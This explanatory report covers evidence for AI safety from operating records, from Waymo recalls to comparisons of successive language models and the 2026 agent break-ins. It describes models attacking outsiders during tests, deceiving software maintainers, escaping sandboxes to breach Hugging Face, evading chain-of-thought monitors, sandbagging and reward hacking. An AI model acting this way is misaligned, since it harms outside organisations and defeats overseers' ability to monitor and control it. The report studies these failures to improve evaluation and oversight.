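In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded similar incidents with cameras on its buses.

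Waymo changed the software in November and announced a recall in December. The company reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the defect could cause a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus to set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Waymo considered the fix sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

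The failure happened again in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating those incidents among others. By the time that investigation opened, the district had counted 23 illegal passings, including some after the recall, according to Education Week (2026). In November NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked. It said most of the incidents it knew of had occurred after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

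The update may still have helped. Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled after the first investigation began, and news coverage gave people more reason to look for the problem. To calculate a failure rate, investigators would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the update. Waymo says it has received no citations for passing stopped buses since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

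Something similar happened on freeways. In June 2026 Waymo recalled over 3,800 vehicles because they might drive into closed construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). The company resumed freeway service that summer. Between 1 October and 9 November its cars had 11 more incidents in closed lanes, none of which caused a collision, according to AutoSpies. California then banned Waymo from the state's freeways. The company stopped using freeways nationwide and filed a second recall (Engadget, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). The second recall covered 4,488 vehicles from two generations of Waymo's driving system, so what investigators learn about the cause should be useful for both.

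The 82% reduction in injury crashes provides little information about either problem. A car that passes a school bus appears in the crash data only if it hits someone, and Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. The method that makes Waymo's crash record persuasive does not count either kind of incident, though both are precursors to crashes.

### Expanding a fleet in steps

If a company cannot prove its cars safe before releasing them, it can start with a few and add more as those operate safely. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how quickly a company can expand its fleet without taking more risk than it intended. They define a "mishap" as an accident that the self-driving system causes.

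Before the first trip, the assessor states a probability *P* that the system will never cause a mishap. If it can cause one, it does so on each trip with some unknown probability *q*. After *a* trips without a mishap, the chance that the next *b* trips will also go well is

$$R=\frac{P+(1-P)(1-q)^{a+b}}{P+(1-P)(1-q)^{a}}$$

The assessor doesn't know *q*, so the method uses the value that makes *R* smallest. That value is intermediate, because a car with a large *q* would probably have crashed already, and one with a tiny *q* will probably get through the next stage too.

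Suppose the assessor wants 95% confidence in the next stage. A prior confidence of 82% is enough to allow as many trips as the cars have already made, and 92% is enough for five times as many. Allowing a hundred times as many trips requires a prior confidence of almost 95%, so the safe trips already made add almost nothing to the assessor's confidence.

In one example, five vehicles doing a simple job in a protected place, such as trucks in a mine, run for two years without a mishap, for a total of 120 vehicle-months. With 92% prior confidence, that record supports another 600 vehicle-months of operation. Five vehicles would take ten years to use up this allowance, but if the company adds ten vehicles every month, it lasts only about ten months. Each safe month extends the allowance, so the company can keep expanding as long as there are no mishaps. Adding three vehicles a month for the first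 year and ten a month after that would keep the allowance above 15 months throughout.

Few assessors would claim a large chance that a car on public roads is perfect. They might instead be 80% sure that its accident rate is below one in 100 million kilometres, which has nearly the same effect over a short trial. If 90% confidence in each stage is enough, a month without an accident in one car justifies a month with three cars, and another month without an accident justifies a month with nine. If all 13 vehicle-months pass without an accident, the nine cars could run for another 4.3 months.

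The calculation assumes that neither the cars nor the way people use them will change. Past trips must also resemble future ones, so a summer trial is poor evidence about winter driving. Bishop and colleagues say these conditions may hold in a mine or a factory but do not currently hold for cars meant for mass use on public roads, because developers change them too often. The method then applies only between updates, unless the company can show that each update left the cars at least as safe, which is difficult (see the section on replacing proven software). Taking cars onto freeways for the first time is also a change of use, so years of city driving would not count as evidence of safety there.

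A single mishap destroys all the confidence that this method has built up. That is sensible in a trial, where an early accident would be alarming, but a large fleet will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe. Once there have been many accidents, ordinary statistics can measure the rate, but Bishop and colleagues had not yet worked out what to do when there have been only a few. They also warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may make the failure rate fluctuate rather than steadily fall. The school bus and freeway incidents are consistent with that, but also with a partial improvement in a fleet that was driving more.

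### Advantages over general-purpose AI

Waymo has advantages that a company with a general-purpose AI model usually lacks. A crash is hard to miss, and the law requires Waymo to report it, whereas a model's bad advice may cause harm weeks later to someone the developer never hears from.

Failures are also easier to define for driverless cars than for chatbots. Passing a school bus with its lights flashing is illegal whoever is in the car, but whether a chatbot's answer is a failure may depend on who asked and why. Miles are a natural measure of a car's exposure to risk. The number of conversations is a less useful measure for a chatbot, because a million conversations about recipes provide little evidence about how it handles questions about medicines.

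Finally, a recorded street scene contains most of the information the car needed, so engineers can replay it to the next version of the software. Developers can also replay past conversations to a new language model, but an AI agent's actions may also depend on websites, files and other programs that have changed since.

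## Successive language models: what changes and what persists

In September 2026, two organisations compared the same pair of AI models and reached opposite conclusions about which was better behaved. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra as the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that Astra attacked outsiders more than four times as often as Sol in a simulated hacking exercise.

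Both are language models, which are programs that generate text a piece at a time. They can also run commands or use websites if a developer connects them to the right tools.

### Why a successor is not a repaired copy

After the Heathrow accident, Rolls-Royce redesigned one part of an engine and left the rest alone. A developer can't fix a language model this way, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts together, and nobody can pick out and replace the ones responsible for flattery or false claims. For a new generation, a developer typically trains on different data, sets different practice tasks and connects the model to different tools. OpenAI says its alignment work on Astra ranged from the mix of data in early training to the grading of later practice. Astra's architecture seems to have changed too. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new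 more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at its "looped Transformers", which pass data through the same layers repeatedly.

When so much changes at once, some behaviour changes unintentionally. An example is a model's control over its *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working through a problem. Developers use other models to monitor this text for signs of misconduct, which is useful only if the model can't easily remove those signs. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. The score for such control then rose from 16.1% in Sol to 60.9% in Astra, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI says the ability grew during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. The company is fairly confident that its grading put no significant direct pressure on the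 chain of thought, and quite confident that the architecture did not cause the increase. It released Astra while still looking for the cause.

Developers also make smaller changes between generations, such as a little extra training or new standing instructions. According to the system card, its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI first released, so a single name can cover several slightly different models.

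Instructions alone can greatly reduce the harm a model causes, but the benefit can vary between models. In simulated office work, Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of runs. When OpenAI added a policy on when to stop and ask the user, the rate fell to 8.0%. The same policy lowered Astra's rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra had less room to improve, but a company that assumed the policy would help Astra as much as it helped Sol would have badly overestimated its benefit.

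### AISI's simulated hacking contests

AISI based its test on incidents earlier in 2026, described in the next section, in which models attacked real outsiders during security exercises. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 invented hacking contests. In each one, the model must break into a named target, its earlier attempts have failed, and it seems to have internet access by accident. A second AI model simulates all the computers by writing the replies that real ones would give.

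The researchers ran each contest five times and recorded how far the model went in attacking outsiders. In the most serious cases, it tried to plant malicious code in free software that the target might use (a supply-chain attack). In some runs, it used fake identities to deceive the software's maintainers, or made harmless contributions first to win their trust.

Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the earlier GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are separate from the models and would probably have blocked much of this activity. The percentages therefore describe the models' own behaviour rather than the risk from the public service.

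The gap between Astra and Sol is very unlikely to be due to chance. Selection could explain a little of it, because AISI chose the ten contests in which Astra had most often misbehaved in early trials. Astra attempted delivery in 26 of 50 runs on those ten, but its rate on the other 90 was still about 27%.

AISI also added one sentence to the instructions for those ten contests: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Astra's attempts fell from 26 in 50 runs to four in 49. The clearer instruction prevented most of the attempts, but four after an explicit prohibition is still a lot.

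*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, November 2026) reports results from the same kind of test on eight models. The table combines measurements from both AISI reports with OpenAI's scores on HealthBench, a public test of answers to medical questions.

| Measurement | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional, score out of 100 | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
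| HealthBench Consensus, score out of 100 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Stated that the replies from its tools were fake | under 10% | 24% | 89% |
| Asked the operator for permission to take a particular action (ten contests) | never | never | 82% |

The three models gave steadily better answers on the professional medical test, which covers use by clinicians, but the Consensus score hardly changed. The same few faults may have persisted, but OpenAI thinks HealthBench is nearing the point where noise hides any real difference between models.

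The last row describes a behaviour that AISI did not see in the two earlier models. When Astra asked for permission, the test software always sent the same automatic reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs on those ten contests, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. Even years of experience with GPT-5.5 and Sol could not have revealed that this reply was dangerous, because neither model asked for permission.

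### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI's results for the same two models look very different. The first five rows below come from OpenAI's own tests, which it ran without its usual safeguards and reported in the system card. The sixth comes from Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra before release.

| Unwanted behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had refused a command | 5% | 0% |
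| Looked for a way round a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked off-limits computers during a hacking problem | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |

Astra was also more honest about its work than Sol. In coding tasks that OpenAI had chosen to provoke dishonesty, Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra.

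The third row is the hardest to reconcile with AISI's findings. OpenAI took some of the most difficult problems from an academic hacking benchmark and planted an easier route to the answer in the computers running the exercise, which were off limits. The setup is much like AISI's test, in which a model stuck on a hard problem can succeed only by attacking something it shouldn't. Sol took the planted route in more than half its runs, and Astra never did.

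One explanation is that training taught Astra a narrower lesson than OpenAI hoped. The company had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks, though it says it did not build training exercises to match this test. The training may have worked well against tampering with test equipment but less well against attacking strangers' software.

Another explanation is that Astra suspected both tests were artificial, and that this affected its behavior differently in each. A model may behave better than usual if it suspects its conduct is being tested, but worse if it thinks its victims are imaginary. In AISI's test, Astra sometimes justified attacking in its reasoning on the grounds that the scenario was simulated. In OpenAI's, it often considered whether someone had made the problem impossible on purpose.

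Neither explanation is well established. AISI found that Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and that some of its evidence that targets were fake was false. Astra once dismissed a 64-character code as synthetic because it miscounted the characters as 63. Even so, OpenAI's claim that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" is too broad, because Astra did better on most behaviours that OpenAI measured but clearly worse on one that AISI measured.

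OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports another regression, stating that Astra's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol". Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information, and when researchers asked it to underperform on a test without getting caught, it could do so. Just telling it about a monitor could make it write much shorter reasoning. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra can do this, not that it does so habitually. Even so, the reduced monitorability makes every comparison that relies on reading the model's reasoning less certain.

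### How the choice of test affects the comparison

Developers often build tests from an old model's mistakes, which biases the tests against that model. Suppose two models each make an error in 5% of conversations, independently of each other. If both are tested on the conversations the old model got wrong, the old model will fail all of them, except any it happens to get right on a second attempt, and the new model will fail 5%. The new model will seem to have removed 95% of the errors even though it is no better overall.

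Several of OpenAI's comparisons have some of this bias. The company attacked earlier GPT models to generate its fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. It measures false statements on conversations in which users of earlier models reported an error. These are good ways to check whether old mistakes have gone away, but they exaggerate general progress. OpenAI acknowledges that scores on such difficult cases do not represent ordinary use.

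The tests also change. OpenAI dropped two older tests of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or website to try to take control of a model, because recent models scored almost perfectly on them. It also expanded the categories of misconduct it tracks from six to 11, and it warns readers not to compare scores directly with those in earlier cards.

Revising a test can change its results considerably, as AISI's tests of Astra show. The system card reports an early version, in which Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. After AISI made the simulation more realistic, the rate was 29%. In November, with the same number of contests, AISI reported 32% for Astra and 7% for Sol. The increase hints that Astra didn't attack only because the simulation was unconvincing, since a more realistic simulation might then have lowered the rate. But this is weak evidence,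 because AISI changed several things at once and Astra still called its tools' replies fake in most runs.

In April 2026 AISI reported that models' tendency to flatter users depends on how users phrase their messages. A comparison of flattery between two generations of models therefore needs to use the same phrasing for both, and the result might differ with another phrasing.

### Failures that recur in later models and at other companies

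AISI's November results also cover Anthropic's Claude models. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason in its chain of thought when it did not try.

| Developer | Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
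| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

Six of the eight models, from two companies that train their models separately, showed the same unusual failure. All eight often investigated an outsider as a possible target, even if they went no further. This is strong evidence that some causes are not specific to any one model. AISI suspects training that rewards finishing the task, though it had no access to the companies' training records and calls its evidence indirect.

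Milder forms of cheating seem just as common. In July, AISI reported that every model it tested had sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations by taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Sol tried in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

Language models have also remained vulnerable to jailbreaks through several generations, although the attacks have become harder to carry out. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 announcement by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, says AISI's testers got round the safety rules of every system they tested. Finding a general way to do this once took them minutes, but it took several hours for a later generation of models, about 40 times as long.

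The rates in the table vary widely from one model to the next. Between successive models from the same company, the rate rose three times and fell three times. These are few cases, and AISI chose the behaviour because it had already caused trouble. Still, an assessor would have little basis for more than 50% confidence that the next model would be no worse on this test. At that level of confidence, an old record counts for little, as with replacement shutdown software.

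The last column is a better guide to future models than the rates are. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but mostly because it expected to fail or ran into obstacles. A more capable successor will meet fewer obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to Sol and Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. GPT-5.5's reasoning gave grounds to worry about the next model that a count of its attacks did not.

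Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5 and more often gave the right reason for stopping. They also recognised far more often that AISI was testing their alignment, so AISI says it cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

The clearest practical evidence of continuity comes from AISI, which turned past incidents into a set of contests, gave them to a new model before its public release, and found the same kind of failure. The FAA used old engine failures in much the same way when it assessed the Boeing 777. AISI notes that such a test will not find failures that no earlier model has had.

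Predictions of a new model's abilities have been less successful. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Sol failed in every attempt. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. A configuration mistake had given the models a better start than AISI intended, but Sol's record would still have been a poor guide to Astra's ability.

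### Eleven weeks in service

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report from early December, says GPT-6.2 Astra became generally available two weeks earlier. The original Astra was therefore the latest model in its line for about eleven weeks. The FAA averages engine shutdowns over 12 months, so a language model judged the same way would have a successor before its first averaging period ended.

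A language model can get a lot of use even if it is soon replaced. A service that handled a million tasks a day would complete 75 million in about eleven weeks. If none of them went seriously wrong, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in 25 million. Reactors and driverless cars have too little exposure for confident claims about their worst accidents, but a popular language model can have more than enough conversations. However, most of those conversations take place after release, and by the time anyone has analysed them, the developer may be about to replace the model.

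Before release, the numbers are much smaller. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had both Sol and Astra redo the last step in a simulation. A monitor flagged 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. That is a 53% reduction, though allowing for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. This test is better evidence of general improvement than most of OpenAI's others, because OpenAI did not choose these tasks because Sol had made mistakes on them. Astra did worse in at least one way, searching for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol.

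Neither model received a flag at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, Astra's rate of such actions is probably below one in 18,000. At a million tasks a day, a rate at that limit would still mean 55 such actions a day, or about 4,000 in eleven weeks. Astra's rate at the next level down, 34 in 54,218, would mean more than 600 a day. Public use differs from the work of OpenAI's staff, so these figures only illustrate the scale.

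### Where the rule of three goes wrong

The limit of one in 18,000 assumes that the monitor would have noticed every failure and that the model behaved as it would in real use. Let *p* be the true chance of failure in a task, *d* the share of failures that the monitor catches, and *a* the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test and therefore behaves well. A run produces a recorded failure with probability *pd*(1 − *a*). After *n* runs without one, the rule of three limits that product, so

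$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n\,d\,(1-a)}$$

If the monitor detects half the failures and the model recognises half the tests, the limit on *p* from OpenAI's 54,218 tasks rises from one in 18,000 to one in 4,500. If the model recognises every test, *a* equals one and the tests put no limit on *p*.

Nobody knows *d* very well, and it can change between generations. OpenAI's monitor relied on the models' chains of thought, where Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating. If worse detection explained the whole drop from 73 flags to 34, the monitor would have to be less than half as good at catching Astra's failures as Sol's. That is a large difference, so some of the improvement is probably real, but OpenAI's own findings about monitoring make it hard to say how much.

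A monitor can also miss a failure because the model's reasoning justifies it. Mythos 5 often described real people as simulated and then attacked them. Anthropic concluded from one of its own incidents that its monitor would probably have missed this behaviour because the reasoning made it look acceptable.

Estimates of *a* depend on how researchers look for awareness. In AISI's contests, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment in 45% of its answers. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the true figure could lie between the two, or outside them if a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research found open signs of awareness in 50.6% of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting, so it declined to treat Astra's low rate of misconduct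 as substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

In OpenAI's simulation of staff tasks, open awareness of being tested was less common, at 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol. Even without the tasks in which either model showed it, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra did better because it recognised the test, although a model could recognise a test without saying so.

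Failures that cluster in rare situations cause a different problem. If one task in 100,000 puts a model in a situation where it misbehaves half the time, the overall failure rate is one in 200,000. The model would have about a 76% chance of completing 54,218 tasks without a failure. The resulting upper limit on the failure rate, one in 18,000, would be correct for that mix of tasks, but a security firm that used the model only in the rare situation could see it fail half the time. Ariane 5's designers made a similar mistake when they reused software proven on Ariane 4, which flew a different trajectory.

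Clustering also makes repeated tests less informative. Five hundred independent runs without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.6%. If the runs came from 100 contests, each repeated five times with the same result every time, they would be only as informative as 100 runs, and the limit would be 3%.

A model's clean result in one situation can reveal little about how it will behave in another. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's contests. But when the researchers reconstructed the July incident and let several models take over from Mythos 5 just as it was about to submit its malicious code, GPT-5.5 frequently continued the attack. It did so even in versions of the scenario where, if asked directly, it said that continuing would harm real people.

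## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and what was learned from them

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

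The models had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it gives its released models, but it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had nevertheless exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

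OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, and it found that Claude models had also broken into real organisations. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Anthropic's published accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outsider's systems during a test. Anthropic finds out in August. |
| April | The earliest of three further break-ins by Claude models. Anthropic finds out in July. |
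| May | OpenAI agents in training leave messages for one another and reach the internet. An internal team sees some of this. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to the agents' messages. They let the test continue. |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken control of a shared software service. It rebuilds the service and resumes testing. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
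| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI investigates another alert, connects it to Hugging Face and announces its involvement. |
| 23–30 July | Anthropic searches its records and announces three break-ins. |
| 4 August | AISI reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. |

### The fix that lasted two days

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the weakness that agents had used to take control of the shared service, reported it to the software's maker, and withdrew a password that many of the agents shared. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw.

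The flaw was new, but most of the conditions behind the first escape had not changed. Some of the test's tasks were still impossible, the agents could still reach a service that was connected to the internet, and no monitor was reading their reasoning. OpenAI had also trained the main model involved, an internal research model, while the messages and the internet access were available. Its later review found that training had rewarded some agents for this kind of behaviour. By July the model had probably made a habit of the behaviour that the weakness in the training computers had allowed, so repairing the computers was not enough. BOAC made a similar mistake when it returned its modified Comets to service without knowing why the first one had broken up.

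On 19 July, agents running a different internal model regained control of the service without needing a new flaw. They used material that earlier agents had left there, which OpenAI had not cleaned up because it had not yet discovered the earlier theft. The second model had gone through different late-stage training, but it could use the first model's work because the two shared the same computers.

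OpenAI had another containment failure on 20 September. The company had said on 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that some research work was resuming under new controls and that other work still needed upgrades. The September failure could therefore have been in a system that OpenAI had not yet corrected, or it could have come from a new flaw or an old one that the correction had missed. The explanation cannot be determined from the August reports. The difference matters because only the first explanation would leave the new controls untested.

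### Lessons about the models

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. Claude had been told during the tests that it had no internet access when it did, so it had some reason to think real computers were part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, Anthropic said it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now also blamed two faults in the models: they read evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and they were reckless in pursuing a task.

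The models gave different justifications for their actions. The early Opus 4.6 described an outsider's computers as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 identified the company it had reached as a real one with nearly the same name as the fictional target, but treated the attack as permitted. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as simulated, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Some of OpenAI's agents described Hugging Face as an unrelated company and the attack as probably unauthorised, then carried on. A few refused to take part. Training a model out of one of these justifications might do little about the others.

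To test whether newer models would do better, Anthropic replayed three of the incidents from a point just before the original model did something harmful. The table gives the approximate share of replays in which each model held back on its next turn.

| Incident | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| An internal research model breaks into a company it found by scanning the internet | near 0% | near 0% | 75% |
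| Opus 4.7 attacks a company with a similar name to its target | 17% | just under 50% | 82% |

The newer models were generally more cautious, but Opus 5 held back every time in one incident and hardly ever in another, where the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. The tests were limited because each model took only one turn, continuing from another model's actions. Still, they suggest that a lesson can carry over to a new model in one situation but not in another that looks very similar.

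Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the two newer models did so in about 30%. In AISI's similar contests, described in the previous section, the newer models tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1% of runs. The tests measure different actions, so the evidence that the newer models are better is stronger than the evidence for how much better they are.

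Later re-runs weakened one encouraging result from July. The internal research model, the newest of the three in Anthropic's first report, had stopped on its own when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three incidents were too few to be confident. When its researchers later re-ran the model from the moment it had stopped, it backed off only about 5.5% of the time.

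The best evidence of a cause that later models could share, training in which cheating can earn a reward, comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training exercises where cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other computers. The version from before this training misbehaved less, and so did several released Claude models. OpenAI's review also supports this explanation. It found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to OpenAI's internal research model.

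Both companies therefore have reason to fix faulty training exercises whatever model they train next. Fixing them is a large job. When Anthropic froze changes to its exercises for about a month in the spring, it found problems in over 10% of them, and its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. But faulty exercises don't explain everything. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause and no sign that the habit grew during training.

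### Lessons about tests, permissions and monitoring

Impossible tasks played a part at both companies. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. At Anthropic, the early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into someone else's systems.

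These were different models in tests built by different people, so this lesson is more likely than most of the year's lessons to apply elsewhere. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a task has a solution before they set it. OpenAI is expanding the training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

METR's investigation also changed the explanation of what the agents were after. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's data, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. They had already worked out the secret codes they were supposed to capture, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject a code obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company to get round this check, which OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include. Hiding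 the answers better would not have stopped them.

Clear limits greatly changed Claude's behavior in Anthropic's replays. In Anthropic's tests, Claude had been told that it had no internet access but not which systems were off limits. When researchers replayed the Opus 4.7 incident unchanged, the model used or attacked the real company's systems in about 69% of runs. Adding evidence that the company was real hardly changed the rate, which was 67%. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. An explicit instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

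In AISI's contests, a single sentence about scope had likewise prevented most of the attacks by OpenAI's Astra, so stating the scope has helped with models from two companies. Anthropic now requires its outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the test, because a description can turn out to be false, as it did here.

Blocking internet access would have prevented Anthropic's four break-ins, but that isn't an option when a test requires access. In the AISI test that went wrong, AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

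Both companies had also left a gap in their monitoring around tests, which they treated as places where nothing real could happen. OpenAI used automated monitors to read the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and many models in training, but not the agents in these tests. Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort in April, moving about 150 product engineers to security and related work, but later wrote that the effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

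OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company had improved the monitor using knowledge of this incident, so it may not work as well on a different one. Anthropic's equivalent monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, but another Anthropic monitor, which can block an action before it happens, did catch the behaviour.

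OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. Because the rule is based on capability, it covers models OpenAI has not built yet, much as the British rule of 1956 covered every new pressure cabin.

### A fault shared through a contractor

All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in test environments built by one company, Irregular. In each case, a setup mistake had left internet access open without either company knowing. Each incident involved a different model, so the same fault kept leading to break-ins as Anthropic changed the model being tested.

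The test environment had changed too little, and a search after the January break-in could have protected the three models that followed. The usual worry about AI, and the argument from aviation, is instead that experience goes out of date because the models change so fast. Anthropic's reports cover only its own tests, so they do not show whether Irregular's work for other customers had the same fault.

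OpenAI said its escape was unconnected with the incidents involving Irregular and AISI, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an account on a personal website that tracks corrections to the companies' statements.

### Warnings that did not reach the right people

OpenAI had about six weeks' warning. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and getting internet access it should not have had. On 27 June an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. When the shared service failed in July, the managers handling the incident did not know about the board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them.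 As with the engineer's warning after Davis-Besse, the information did not reach the people who needed it.

OpenAI was also slow to recognise that its own agents were behind the attack. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced it, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI realised its agents were responsible three days later, when it found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

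OpenAI has since set rules for who must be told when a model misbehaves and who can stop a run. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules don't depend on how a particular model behaves, so they should apply to any successor. The reports from August were too early to show whether staff will follow the rules under pressure.

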